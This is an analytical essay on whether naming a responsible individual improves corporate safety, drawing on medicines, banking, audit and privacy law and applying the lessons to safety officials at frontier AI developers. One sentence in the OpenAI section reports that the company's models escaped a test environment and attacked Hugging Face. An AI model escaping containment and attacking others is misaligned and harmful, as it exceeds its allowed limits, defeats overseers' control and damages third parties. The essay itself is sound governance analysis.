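In a statement reproduced in EMA's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*, Roche accepted all the inspection findings and said it had worked to correct them quickly. The Commission was satisfied with the corrections and with the company's longer-term commitments. Taylor (2017) reported in *European Regulatory Roundup* that the Commission concluded the unassessed information had not changed the medicines' balance of benefits and risks, and that there was "no actual risk to public health or patient safety".

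The law firm Van Bael & Bellis welcomed the decision in *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017). It saw the decision as a sign that the Commission wanted companies to improve their compliance and would accept a strong repair programme instead of pursuing a case to the end. A company that expects credit for repairs has a reason to admit its failings and pay to fix them.

There is also a case for a fine. Roche could not have known that the reports were harmless until it had assessed them. If authorities fine companies only when patients turn out to have been harmed, the punishment depends partly on luck, and companies have less reason to look for problems early. The two critical findings at the second inspection also suggest that the repairs had not gone smoothly. On the other hand, the investigation, the extra work and the publicity must have been costly for Roche even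 without a fine. It is hard to say whether a fine would have made other companies more careful.

### Effects on patients

EMA's review of the Roche data covered the 19 medicines with EU-wide licences and various nationally licensed ones, and found no important new safety concerns (*European Medicines Agency finalises review of medicines concerned by Roche pharmacovigilance inspection*). Additional data that Roche supplied up to 2016 did not change that conclusion or lead to changes in the medicines' licences.

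This is good evidence that the backlog did not hide a large, obvious danger. It is weaker evidence about smaller risks, because records made for insurance may lack the medical details needed to judge what caused a death. The inspection was still worthwhile, because until someone assessed the reports, regulators could not tell whether the backlog was harmless or contained warnings of a serious side effect.

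In 2014/15, the MHRA issued seven critical findings about signals, some of them to companies that had not fixed problems raised at earlier inspections. When some companies did the overdue work, they found new signals and updated their product information, so patients and doctors received warnings later than they should have. The MHRA's summary does not name the medicines or estimate how many people had taken them in the meantime, so it is impossible to calculate how much harm the delay caused or how much the inspections prevented.

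Inspectors can sometimes find a weakness before patients are exposed to it. In 2021/22, they examined a company that sold a medicine with a pregnancy prevention programme and planned to launch a related medicine. The existing programme had serious failings, which the company blamed on a lack of resources, and the company intended to use the same arrangements for the new medicine. The inspectors issued a critical finding because they had no assurance that the company could manage the extra work. If the company fixed its arrangements before the launch, it may have prevented some exposed pregnancies, but nobody can observe how many would have occurred otherwise.

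The published findings also do not capture what companies do because they expect an inspection. A company might hire two more safety staff, correct its master file or audit a neglected contractor a month before inspectors arrive, and then receive fewer findings. To estimate the full benefit of inspections, researchers would need to compare similar companies under different inspection regimes and measure how quickly each detected and acted on real risks.

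## Does naming a responsible individual change what companies do?

The companies whose failings the MHRA described all had to have a qualified person, but they might have done worse without one. Researchers can learn more by comparing companies before and after such a rule, or under different countries' rules. Much of the evidence comes from banking and accounting. Bankers mostly say that personal accountability has made managers more careful. Studies of company accounts, which measure results instead of opinions, have had conflicting results.

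### Four ways it could work

Naming a responsible person may help because colleagues cannot bypass them. If regulators always call the same individual, a manager who wants to hold back bad news has to involve someone with a duty to pass it on. If this explanation is right, companies will answer regulators faster and disclose more after appointing someone, even if the authorities never punish individuals. The effect will disappear wherever managers can deal with regulators without involving that person.

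The benefit could also come from expertise. A specialist who attends planning meetings may notice, before a new helpline opens, that it has no way to forward side-effect reports. If expertise is the reason, faults should fall where the person has the right training and enough time, and change little where a company gives the title to a contractor with ten other clients. A company could then get much of the same benefit by hiring an expert without a legal title.

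Fear of personal sanction works differently. A manager tempted to ignore a problem can weigh the gain against the likely penalty. A 1% chance of a £100,000 fine costs £1,000 on average, which is small next to a £50,000 bonus, although the risk of losing a career may count for more. If fear drives the effect, behaviour should improve most where authorities punish people often or severely, and managers should also be found putting more effort into protecting themselves.

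Clear allocation of duties could help even if nobody fears punishment. When five directors share responsibility for a contractor, each may assume that another has checked it. If the company writes one name next to the task, that person knows to do it. Companies should then forget fewer tasks and hand work over better, with the largest gains in big, complicated organisations. A company could assign each task to a different manager, without having one person oversee everything.

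EU medicines law relies mainly on the contact, the expertise and the allocation of duties, because most penalties fall on the company.

### Drug companies in the United States

The United States is the most natural comparison for medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days and to keep written procedures for collecting and assessing reports. Its inspectors visit companies to check that they comply. But US law does not require a company to appoint an equivalent of the EU's qualified person.

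American law exposes executives to personal liability. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse. Under that decision, managers can be guilty of a misdemeanour if they had the authority to prevent or correct a violation of food and drug law and failed to do so, even if they took no part in it. American drug executives therefore have some reason to fear punishment even without anyone in the European role of qualified person.

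American drug companies are often late in reporting serious and unexpected adverse events to the FDA. In *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (2015), Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic examined about 1.6 million reports that manufacturers sent to the agency between 2004 and 2014. About 10% missed the 15-day limit, and reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports.

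A lower figure for the EU would not prove that qualified persons make companies report on time. The EU's 15-day limit covers all serious reactions, including those already on the label, so the two sets of reports differ. Most large companies also sell in both markets, and their qualified persons oversee reports from around the world. The European rule may therefore improve American reporting too, which would shrink the difference between the two figures.

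A better test would follow American companies as they enter the EU market and appoint a qualified person for the first time. Researchers could compare how often these companies file their US reports on time with how often similar companies that sell only in the United States do. But the new entrants would also have to write a master file and accept European inspections, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of all these requirements.

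### What bankers report

The United Kingdom introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in March 2016, after few senior bankers had been held personally responsible for the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission had complained that bankers claimed ignorance or hid behind collective decisions, and it argued that no one is accountable unless a specific individual is.

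The regime is run by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. Senior managers need a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. They must take reasonable steps to control the business they run, and can be sanctioned personally if they don't. The firm must also keep a map of its management arrangements and certify every year that less senior staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs.

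The most detailed official assessment is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. Of the senior managers who responded, 94% said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better, while 83% saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, and 14% saw no change. The 83% figure is probably more informative, because managers know their own work better than the industry as a whole.

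Some firms gave specific examples, such as better handovers between senior staff and clearer responsibilities on the board. When the PRA's supervisors write to firms after important meetings, they also increasingly use the regime to ask which senior manager will deal with each key risk. In a 2019 internal survey, about 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. These answers fit the idea that allocating duties clearly matters.

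Firms have a reason to give their regulator favourable answers, and the PRA itself advises caution about the survey. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the 120 respondents made up less than 10% of some 1,500 financial institutions. A sample of that size can be large enough if it is representative, but firms would still be tempted to please the regulator even if all of them had replied.

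A survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, avoids part of this problem because its respondents are ordinary employees. The share who agreed that senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the survey covered a widening group of employees, banks faced other reforms in the same years, and the survey had no comparison group of banks without the regime.

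The effect may also weaken further down the organisation. According to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, the trade association UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and reported more caution about risk, but found less evidence of change among other staff.

An academic study, *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024), found similar attitudes in interviews with senior people in the industry. Several described more conscientious decisions, and some also reported greater professionalism and clearer records of how firms reached decisions.

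Australia adopted a comparable regime for banking executives. Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations (*Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, 2023). They found that executives felt more accountable and therefore managed risk more diligently. Only 18 of the 41 interviewees were registered as accountable, according to slides by Sheedy, so some of the evidence comes from colleagues who had watched the executives at work.

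In early results, Sheedy found that registered people felt the most accountable. Registration may be the cause, but registered people also hold more senior jobs and might have felt more accountable anyway.

The PRA did look at one countable behaviour, cutting bonuses after something goes wrong. From 2014 to 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events that led them to reduce a responsible individual's variable pay. But the data did not confirm that the regime had any effect beyond that of the pay rules already in force. Managers may well have become more careful in ways that bonus records do not capture, but the result is a reason not to treat the survey answers as proof of better outcomes.

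### Measured outcomes in accounting

Researchers have better data on accounting, because companies publish accounts every year whether or not a new rule applies. Since 2008, the partner who leads a company's audit in Britain has had to sign the audit report personally. Before then, the firm's signature was enough. The partner's work and authority remained much the same, so the reform comes close to isolating the effect of naming an individual.

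Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the change, using similar companies in the United States and companies in other European countries as comparison groups. For example, if a measure of poor accounting fell by three points in Britain and by one point elsewhere over the same period, the estimated effect of the rule would be a two-point fall.

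They found an improvement. Abnormal accruals fell, so less of the companies' reported profit depended on accounting estimates that business conditions did not explain. Companies became less likely to only just meet an earnings target, a result that can be a sign of adjusted figures. Auditors expressed formal reservations about accounts more often. Audit fees rose significantly, perhaps because partners did more work or wanted payment for the added personal risk.

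*Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu 2017) found that British financial analysts had better information after the signature rule, partly because audits had improved. But the rule took effect during the financial crisis. Comparing British companies with foreign ones helps separate the rule's effects from those of the crisis only if the crisis affected both groups' accounts in much the same way.

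When the Netherlands introduced a similar rule, by contrast, audit quality did not change substantially compared with either earlier years or Britain, which did not yet have the requirement. The data were good enough that an economically important effect would probably have shown up. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, a study of the later American rule, describes the earlier findings from other countries as mixed.

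Audit firms had predicted that naming partners would make no difference. They argued that audits are a team effort and that partners already work under their firm's quality controls and professional inspections, according to *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*. The Dutch result fits that argument. Naming a professional may add little when they already have a reputation to protect and someone checks their work.

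The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a stronger test of whether fear of punishment changes what companies do. Congress passed it after frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. A company's chief executive and finance chief must certify in each quarterly and annual report that, to their knowledge, it contains no important false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can face a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if they did so wilfully.

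In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Cohen, Dey and Lys found that American companies' manipulation of earnings through accounting estimates increased until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, then declined. Manipulation through business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a profit target, increased after the Act. Some executives seem to have switched to a method that did not require them to sign false accounts. The study does not isolate the effect of certification, because the Act also tightened the rules for auditors and the accounting scandals had frightened many boards.

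Share price reactions to certification provide a narrower test. In the summer of 2002, US regulators ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found no significant share price reaction in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007). Hirtle, in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2006), found that bank shares rose. Banks are hard for outsiders to value, so investors may have learned more from bank executives' oaths. But share prices reflect what investors believe, so a rise does not show that executives became more honest.

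### Data protection officers and device makers

EU privacy law provides a test of what a named person can do when they face very little risk of being sanctioned. Since 2018, public bodies and many companies that handle sensitive data or track people on a large scale have had to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation, monitors its compliance and deals with the regulator, but the organisation remains liable for breaches of the law.

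In 2023, 25 privacy authorities examined how the role of data protection officer worked in practice, and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board published the results in January 2024. Most officers said they had the necessary skills and clearly defined tasks. But the authorities also found officers with too few resources, conflicting duties or no regular access to top management, although the law already requires that officers be independent and report directly to top management. The authorities did not measure whether organisations that gave their officers more resources, independence and access handled personal data more safely.

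Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers in five countries for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), before the current EU law applied. They found that officers had the most influence in Germany and the United States, where officers took part in business decisions. German law required many companies to appoint one, but the United States had no general requirement. In France and Spain, privacy staff focused more on formal compliance. The interviews support the idea that it is valuable to involve experts closely in decisions, but they also suggest that companies can do this without a legal duty to appoint someone.

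Comparing data breaches at organisations with and without an officer would be misleading. The law requires officers mainly where the data are sensitive or the monitoring is extensive, so organisations that have them already face greater risks. A good officer may also find breaches that would otherwise be missed, so the number of reported breaches could rise even as security improved. Counts of side-effect reports have the same problem, because a company that looks harder for side effects will report more of them.

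The medical device industry has a role much closer to that of the qualified person. Article 15 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires each manufacturer to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance. That person must have relevant qualifications or experience and ensure that the manufacturer meets its duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. The manufacturer may not put the person at a disadvantage for doing the job properly, an explicit protection that the qualified person lacks.

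The effect of Article 15 is hard to isolate because much stricter rules on device testing and monitoring began at the same time. Manufacturers with fewer than 50 employees may use an outside expert, whereas larger ones need someone within the organisation. Comparing companies just above and just below this limit could show whether an employee does the job better than a contractor, but not how either compares with having nobody in the role.

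### Scapegoats, paperwork and recruitment

Critics worry that a company or regulator will blame the named person for a failure that many people caused. It can be hard to judge whether this has happened, as the case of TSB, a British bank, shows. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the supplier of the new system.

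Supervising that supplier was part of Abarca's job, so there was a good case for holding him responsible. But other executives and the board were also involved in the decision to go ahead, and the PRA did not announce a fine against the chief executive. The reasonable-steps rule offers some protection against scapegoating, because a bad outcome alone does not establish a breach.

The rule also encourages managers to write more down, because they need records to show that they took reasonable steps. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees described managers who "lawyer up" and have a "cover your back" mentality. In the PRA's survey, half the firms said that the regime had increased risk aversion in the industry, and some partly blamed unclear expectations about documentation. More caution may be an improvement in a bank that used to take reckless risks, but it is harder to defend when managers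 spend their time recording decisions that were already sound.

The regime has not obviously paralysed firms. In the PRA's survey, 93% of firms said that people at the right level of seniority were making decisions. The rest saw a tendency to pass decisions too far up. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms*, a legal analysis, warns that a counterproductive culture could develop if managers come to see enforcement as rigid.

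Personal consequences can make written information less useful, as with employment references. A firm that hires a senior manager must ask former employers about the person's conduct, so that people cannot escape a bad record by changing jobs. Hickman and Brener's interviewees said that some firms write vague references because they fear being sued. Yet 85% of the firms in the PRA's survey said the references they received were good enough always or most of the time, so vague references do not seem to have made the system useless.

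The fear that nobody will take the job has less support. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said that the regime had not made any senior role hard to fill. A few had trouble finding heads of operations and non-executive directors. Hickman and Brener were surprised to hear that the regime had little effect on recruitment, and their interviewees did not support reports of candidates demanding "danger money". These sources may miss capable people who never applied, particularly people from technology companies, who are less used to personal regulation. Banks can also pay enough to offset the risk, which a small drug company may not be able to do.

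### Rare enforcement

Regulators have rarely punished people under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR). Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* reports that the regime led to 34 FCA investigations and one successful enforcement action in that time. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, but the cases it had brought by 2020 mainly concerned breaches of older standards. For comparison, PRA-regulated firms had about 7,850 senior management positions, although some people held more than one.

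Firms also rarely reported their own managers. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notices that a firm had disciplined a senior manager for breaching the conduct rules, or roughly one for every 490 positions.

*TTF response to HM Treasury consultation on SMCR* (2023), by the campaign group Transparency Task Force, concludes that the regime failed because regulators were reluctant to use their powers. Hickman and Brener's interviewees were divided. Few penalties could mean that managers prevented problems or that regulators missed them. Some interviewees criticised the FCA for having too few staff, too little expertise and high turnover, which makes it more plausible that regulators missed problems.

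Enforcement counts leave out informal pressure. By 2020 the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate for a senior role, but in the year to September 2020 firms withdrew 98 applications, compared with 1,146 that succeeded. Some firms may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal, and others because their plans had changed.

Most managers reported a change even though there were few cases, so frequent punishment was probably not the main reason. Managers may have exaggerated the change, or a small chance of losing a career may frighten people more than the size and likelihood of fines would suggest. Clear duties could also explain much of the change. The surveys cannot separate these explanations, although the examples that firms gave mostly concern clearer duties and better handovers.

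More cases against individuals have followed. Howard Kennedy's *FCA Enforcement Watch* reports that six of 23 new matters in a recent FCA publication centre on individuals. In one case, the FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, the chief executive of BancTrust, £99,600 for negligently failing to tell it about three matters (Saunders, *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings*). One of the rules he broke requires senior managers to disclose information that the regulator would reasonably expect to receive. This rule resembles the qualified person's duty to volunteer relevant safety information, but it carries a personal penalty.

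### What Britain is keeping

After ten years, the UK is reducing the paperwork while keeping senior managers personally responsible. In April 2026 the regulators made a first set of changes, including removing overlapping certificates and giving firms more time to report updates to managers' responsibilities. The FCA (2026) expected the number of certified roles to fall by around 15%.

The UK government wants to go further and remove annual certification from the statute. Its consultation drew 58 responses, mostly in favour, according to its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Large firms described thousands of repeated assessments each year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A small minority argued that certification supports accountability below the top level, where UK Finance had found less evidence of change.

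On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA estimates that the whole package would save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what they spend on complying with the regime (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). That implies they now spend roughly £430 million a year.

For some senior roles, a firm would check the candidate itself and notify the regulator instead of waiting for approval, much as drug companies do with a qualified person. Lawyers warn that this could let in unsuitable people, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The FCA also accepts that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Managers appointed this way would have the same personal duties as those approved by a regulator.

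The reforms suggest that naming a few people with real authority is easier to justify than certifying everyone who could do harm. But they are weak evidence that naming people works, because the government also wants to cut costs and encourage growth. The regulators are taking comments until 22 January 2027 and expect to introduce the changes in the second half of that year, if Parliament passes the necessary bill.

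## Named safety officials at AI developers

Some frontier developers already have officials of this kind. Anthropic has an officer who must approve decisions to release its models. OpenAI has a head of safety and, until at least mid-2026, also had a head of preparedness. Google DeepMind relies mainly on committees. These arrangements come from company policies, so the companies can change or abolish them without asking a regulator.

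### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a safety framework for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons or sabotage by AI systems. It commits the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. This version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest in early December.

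The officer's main power is to approve decisions about developing and releasing models. Company experts draft a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether its assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already create, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

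An officer could in principle block a release by withholding approval. But the policy does not specify who appoints the officer, who can remove them, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. A chief executive might try to replace an officer who repeatedly withheld approval.

Several of the officer's other duties resemble those of a qualified person. The officer checks that major contracts fit the policy, monitors whether the work has enough resources, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken its own rules. Staff can also report to an executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

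The officer's work continues after a model is released. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly released models, and the officer has to approve each report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes in detail how the company monitors its staff's use of its models. The policy does not expressly let the officer withdraw a released model, though refusing to approve its continued use might have the same effect. The policy also leaves less extreme harms to other company policies. Dangerous medical advice from a model would probably fall outside the officer's written duties, whereas a qualified person has to follow every safety concern about a medicine.

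In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced that Jared Kaplan, the company's co-founder and chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the chief technology officer. Both men were senior enough for colleagues to listen to them, but they also helped lead the work they were supposed to check, so delaying it could hold up their own projects.

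### OpenAI's changing posts

An internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders oversees OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and recommends safeguards. Under the framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Neither the advisory group nor the head of preparedness can therefore stop a release alone.

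The head of preparedness has led OpenAI's work on severe risks, but the post has changed hands often. In 2025 its holder, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to a team working on healthcare, and OpenAI put the governance of this work under the advisory group. That December, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising the post at $555,000 a year plus equity. According to Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026), OpenAI filled it in February 2026 with Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic.

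Five months later OpenAI reorganised again, merging safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

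OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The statement did not mention a head of preparedness. OpenAI and Constantin agree that the work is now divided by subject. This has advantages, since a biologist is better placed than a security engineer to judge a biological risk, but Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. Jain may have one, but OpenAI had not previously named her as the executive in charge of this work.

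These changes would have made it hard for a regulator to know whom to call about a dangerous OpenAI model. EMA, by contrast, has the name of a registered contact at every drug company.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers safeguards for released models and incident response. The framework also affects how OpenAI releases its most dangerous models. In September, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards.

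### Committees at Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities go to corporate bodies for approval. These include the AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg has led, and the Responsibility and Safety Council, which two senior executives have co-chaired. The framework also provides for post-release updates to the safety case, the company's argument that a model is safe enough.

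A council can combine more kinds of expertise than one officer can, and a product manager would find it harder to pressure all its members. But if a council approves a bad release, each member can point to the others. The UK's bank regulators had the same problem with collective decisions before 2016.

### What law and codes require

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the most detailed rules on who should be responsible for what. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. The code divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts:

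- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates, and manage the response to serious incidents.
- At least one other executive, who does not run research or products, supports and monitors that work.
- Internal or external auditors check that the arrangements are adequate.

A developer that divides the work like this, in a way that suits its risks, counts as having met this part of the code. It can also use a different structure. It must describe the structure in its safety framework and give that document to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

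The third role is closest to the qualified person, but the code splits duties that medicines law gives to one individual. It also separates monitoring from research more strictly than Anthropic did in 2024. A chief science officer could own a risk under the code, but to follow the standard structure, the company would need someone else to monitor that risk.

The AI Act requires developers based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps documents for the AI Office and answers its requests. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A qualified person has no such duty to resign. But unlike a qualified person, the representative can be a law firm, and the act gives it no authority over how the developer monitors its models.

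California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, but the law does not require the company to name an individual responsible for this. The law also protects employees who assess or manage severe risks from retaliation if they report certain dangers or violations. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

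Anthropic addresses California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so breaking a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically violate the law. But SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and that ban might cover a company that claimed to follow a policy it was ignoring.

New York came closer to requiring an official when legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments seem to have removed the duty to designate senior personnel. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027.

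### How the posts compare with the qualified person

| Test | Qualified person | Anthropic's officer | OpenAI's head of safety and advisory group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 104 of the EU medicines directive | Company policy | Company policy |
| Registration with a regulator | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Qualifications | "Adequate" knowledge, with medical help if needed | None specified | No legal standard |
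| Authority | Enough to influence the monitoring system, but no veto over sales | Approves releases together with the chief executive | Advises, while the chief executive or a delegate decides |
| Access to information | Any safety information the person considers relevant, including partners' data | Risk reports, internal criticism and staff complaints | Test results and evidence about safeguards |
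| Personal liability | Depends on national law | None specific to the post | None specific to the posts |

Anthropic's officer has more formal power over a release than a qualified person has over the sale of a medicine. But the qualified person's position is much more secure, because the company cannot abolish the post or hide a vacancy from regulators. This difference matters most when safety work becomes expensive, because that is when a company is most likely to want a weaker official.

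Personal liability may also grow for these companies' top executives without reaching their safety staff. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing. Once it is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act will require its chief executive and finance chief to certify its financial reports, but not its safety reports.

### Proposals for an accountable official

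SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further than current state law. It would have required developers to put senior personnel in charge of carrying out their safety protocol, monitoring that work and reporting on it. Each year the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general. An earlier version would have required them to sign under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that provision.

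Researchers have also proposed that AI developers have a chief risk officer, a post borrowed from banking. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society rated 50 practices, including this one, and on average agreed with all of them. This suggests that the idea is uncontroversial in principle, but the experts did not have to choose between it and other uses of the same money.

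*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation and other industries to propose that developers document their safety decisions, including the risks they accepted and why. An official's signature would show whose judgement those records contain. The paper also points out that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable as well as by what was customary. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owners at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. If a safety official proved cheap and useful, a court might similarly fault a developer for not having one, even if no law required it.

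The most prominent recent proposal from industry emphasizes measures other than named officials. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), bases his outline for US legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Their careers do not depend on the company, but they are not responsible for running its monitoring system, so they could complement a named official.

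A federal law could also remove duties that state laws already impose. Mowshowitz doubted that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was better than no new law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### One person, many kinds of risk

There is no agreed standard for what an AI safety official should know. A specialist in biological weapons may know little about computer security, and someone who understands both may never have run a monitoring system. A company could exploit the lack of a standard by appointing a loyal executive with an impressive title.

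The same objection applies to the qualified person, since EU law leaves the company to judge whether a candidate knows enough. This is tolerable because inspectors can later question the person and see whether they understand the system. An AI official could also have named advisers on biology and security, much as a qualified person without medical training has a doctor's help. The comparison is limited, though, because companies have been training people in pharmacovigilance for decades, while the first safety frameworks at AI developers date from 2023.

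Speed is a more serious problem, because a developer may change a model's instructions or the filters around it every week. Suppose Anthropic fixes the contents of a risk report on 1 January, changes a filter on 2 January, and publishes the report on 31 January. If the next report appears six months after the first, readers might not learn of the change until 31 July, almost seven months later. Anthropic would publish something sooner if it released a significantly more capable model, but a new filter alone would not require this.

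No official could review every change, just as no qualified person can read every side-effect report. The official would decide which changes need approval and check samples of the rest. Developers could also tie approval to fixed points in a model's development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should not continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, without structured safety documents. An official could approve those documents at each point. Fixed approval points would work less well for released models, because a dangerous fault may appear between them.

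### A policy the company can rewrite

A developer can change an officer's job by changing its policy, as Anthropic did in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The officer could cite that commitment when colleagues wanted to continue. If a model needed stronger safeguards immediately, though, the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company reduce the risk by temporary means until those safeguards were ready.

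Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The new version separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The firm commitments to delay apply to models that could largely automate AI research, and only in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind.

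Anthropic argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace. This is a serious argument, and an officer might agree with it, but it makes the officer's refusal harder to defend when commercial pressure is greatest.

The company can still choose to stop, as Anthropic made explicit in April. On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause is evidence that a company may act cautiously without a binding rule, but the company can also choose to end it. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) had already attacked the company's safety claims, accusing it of racing to build the self-improving AI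 it warns about.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and some of them strengthened oversight. In April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This gives the officer influence over the policy, but it also means the same person helps write the rules and judges whether the company has followed them.

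SB 53 places a partial check on changes to a developer's legally required framework by requiring the developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The drug system goes further, because a company can rewrite its internal procedures but cannot extend a 15-day reporting deadline set by law.

### Blame without control

A named official could become a scapegoat. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive can accept a risk that safety staff advised against. If a model later caused serious harm as a result, it would be unfair to punish the head of safety for the chief executive's decision, but the public might already associate the risk with her name.

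The solution is to record who decided. If the chief executive could overrule the official only in writing, doing so would move responsibility for that decision to the chief executive. The official would still answer for matters within their control, such as failing to pass on a warning. Britain's reasonable-steps rule for senior bankers works similarly.

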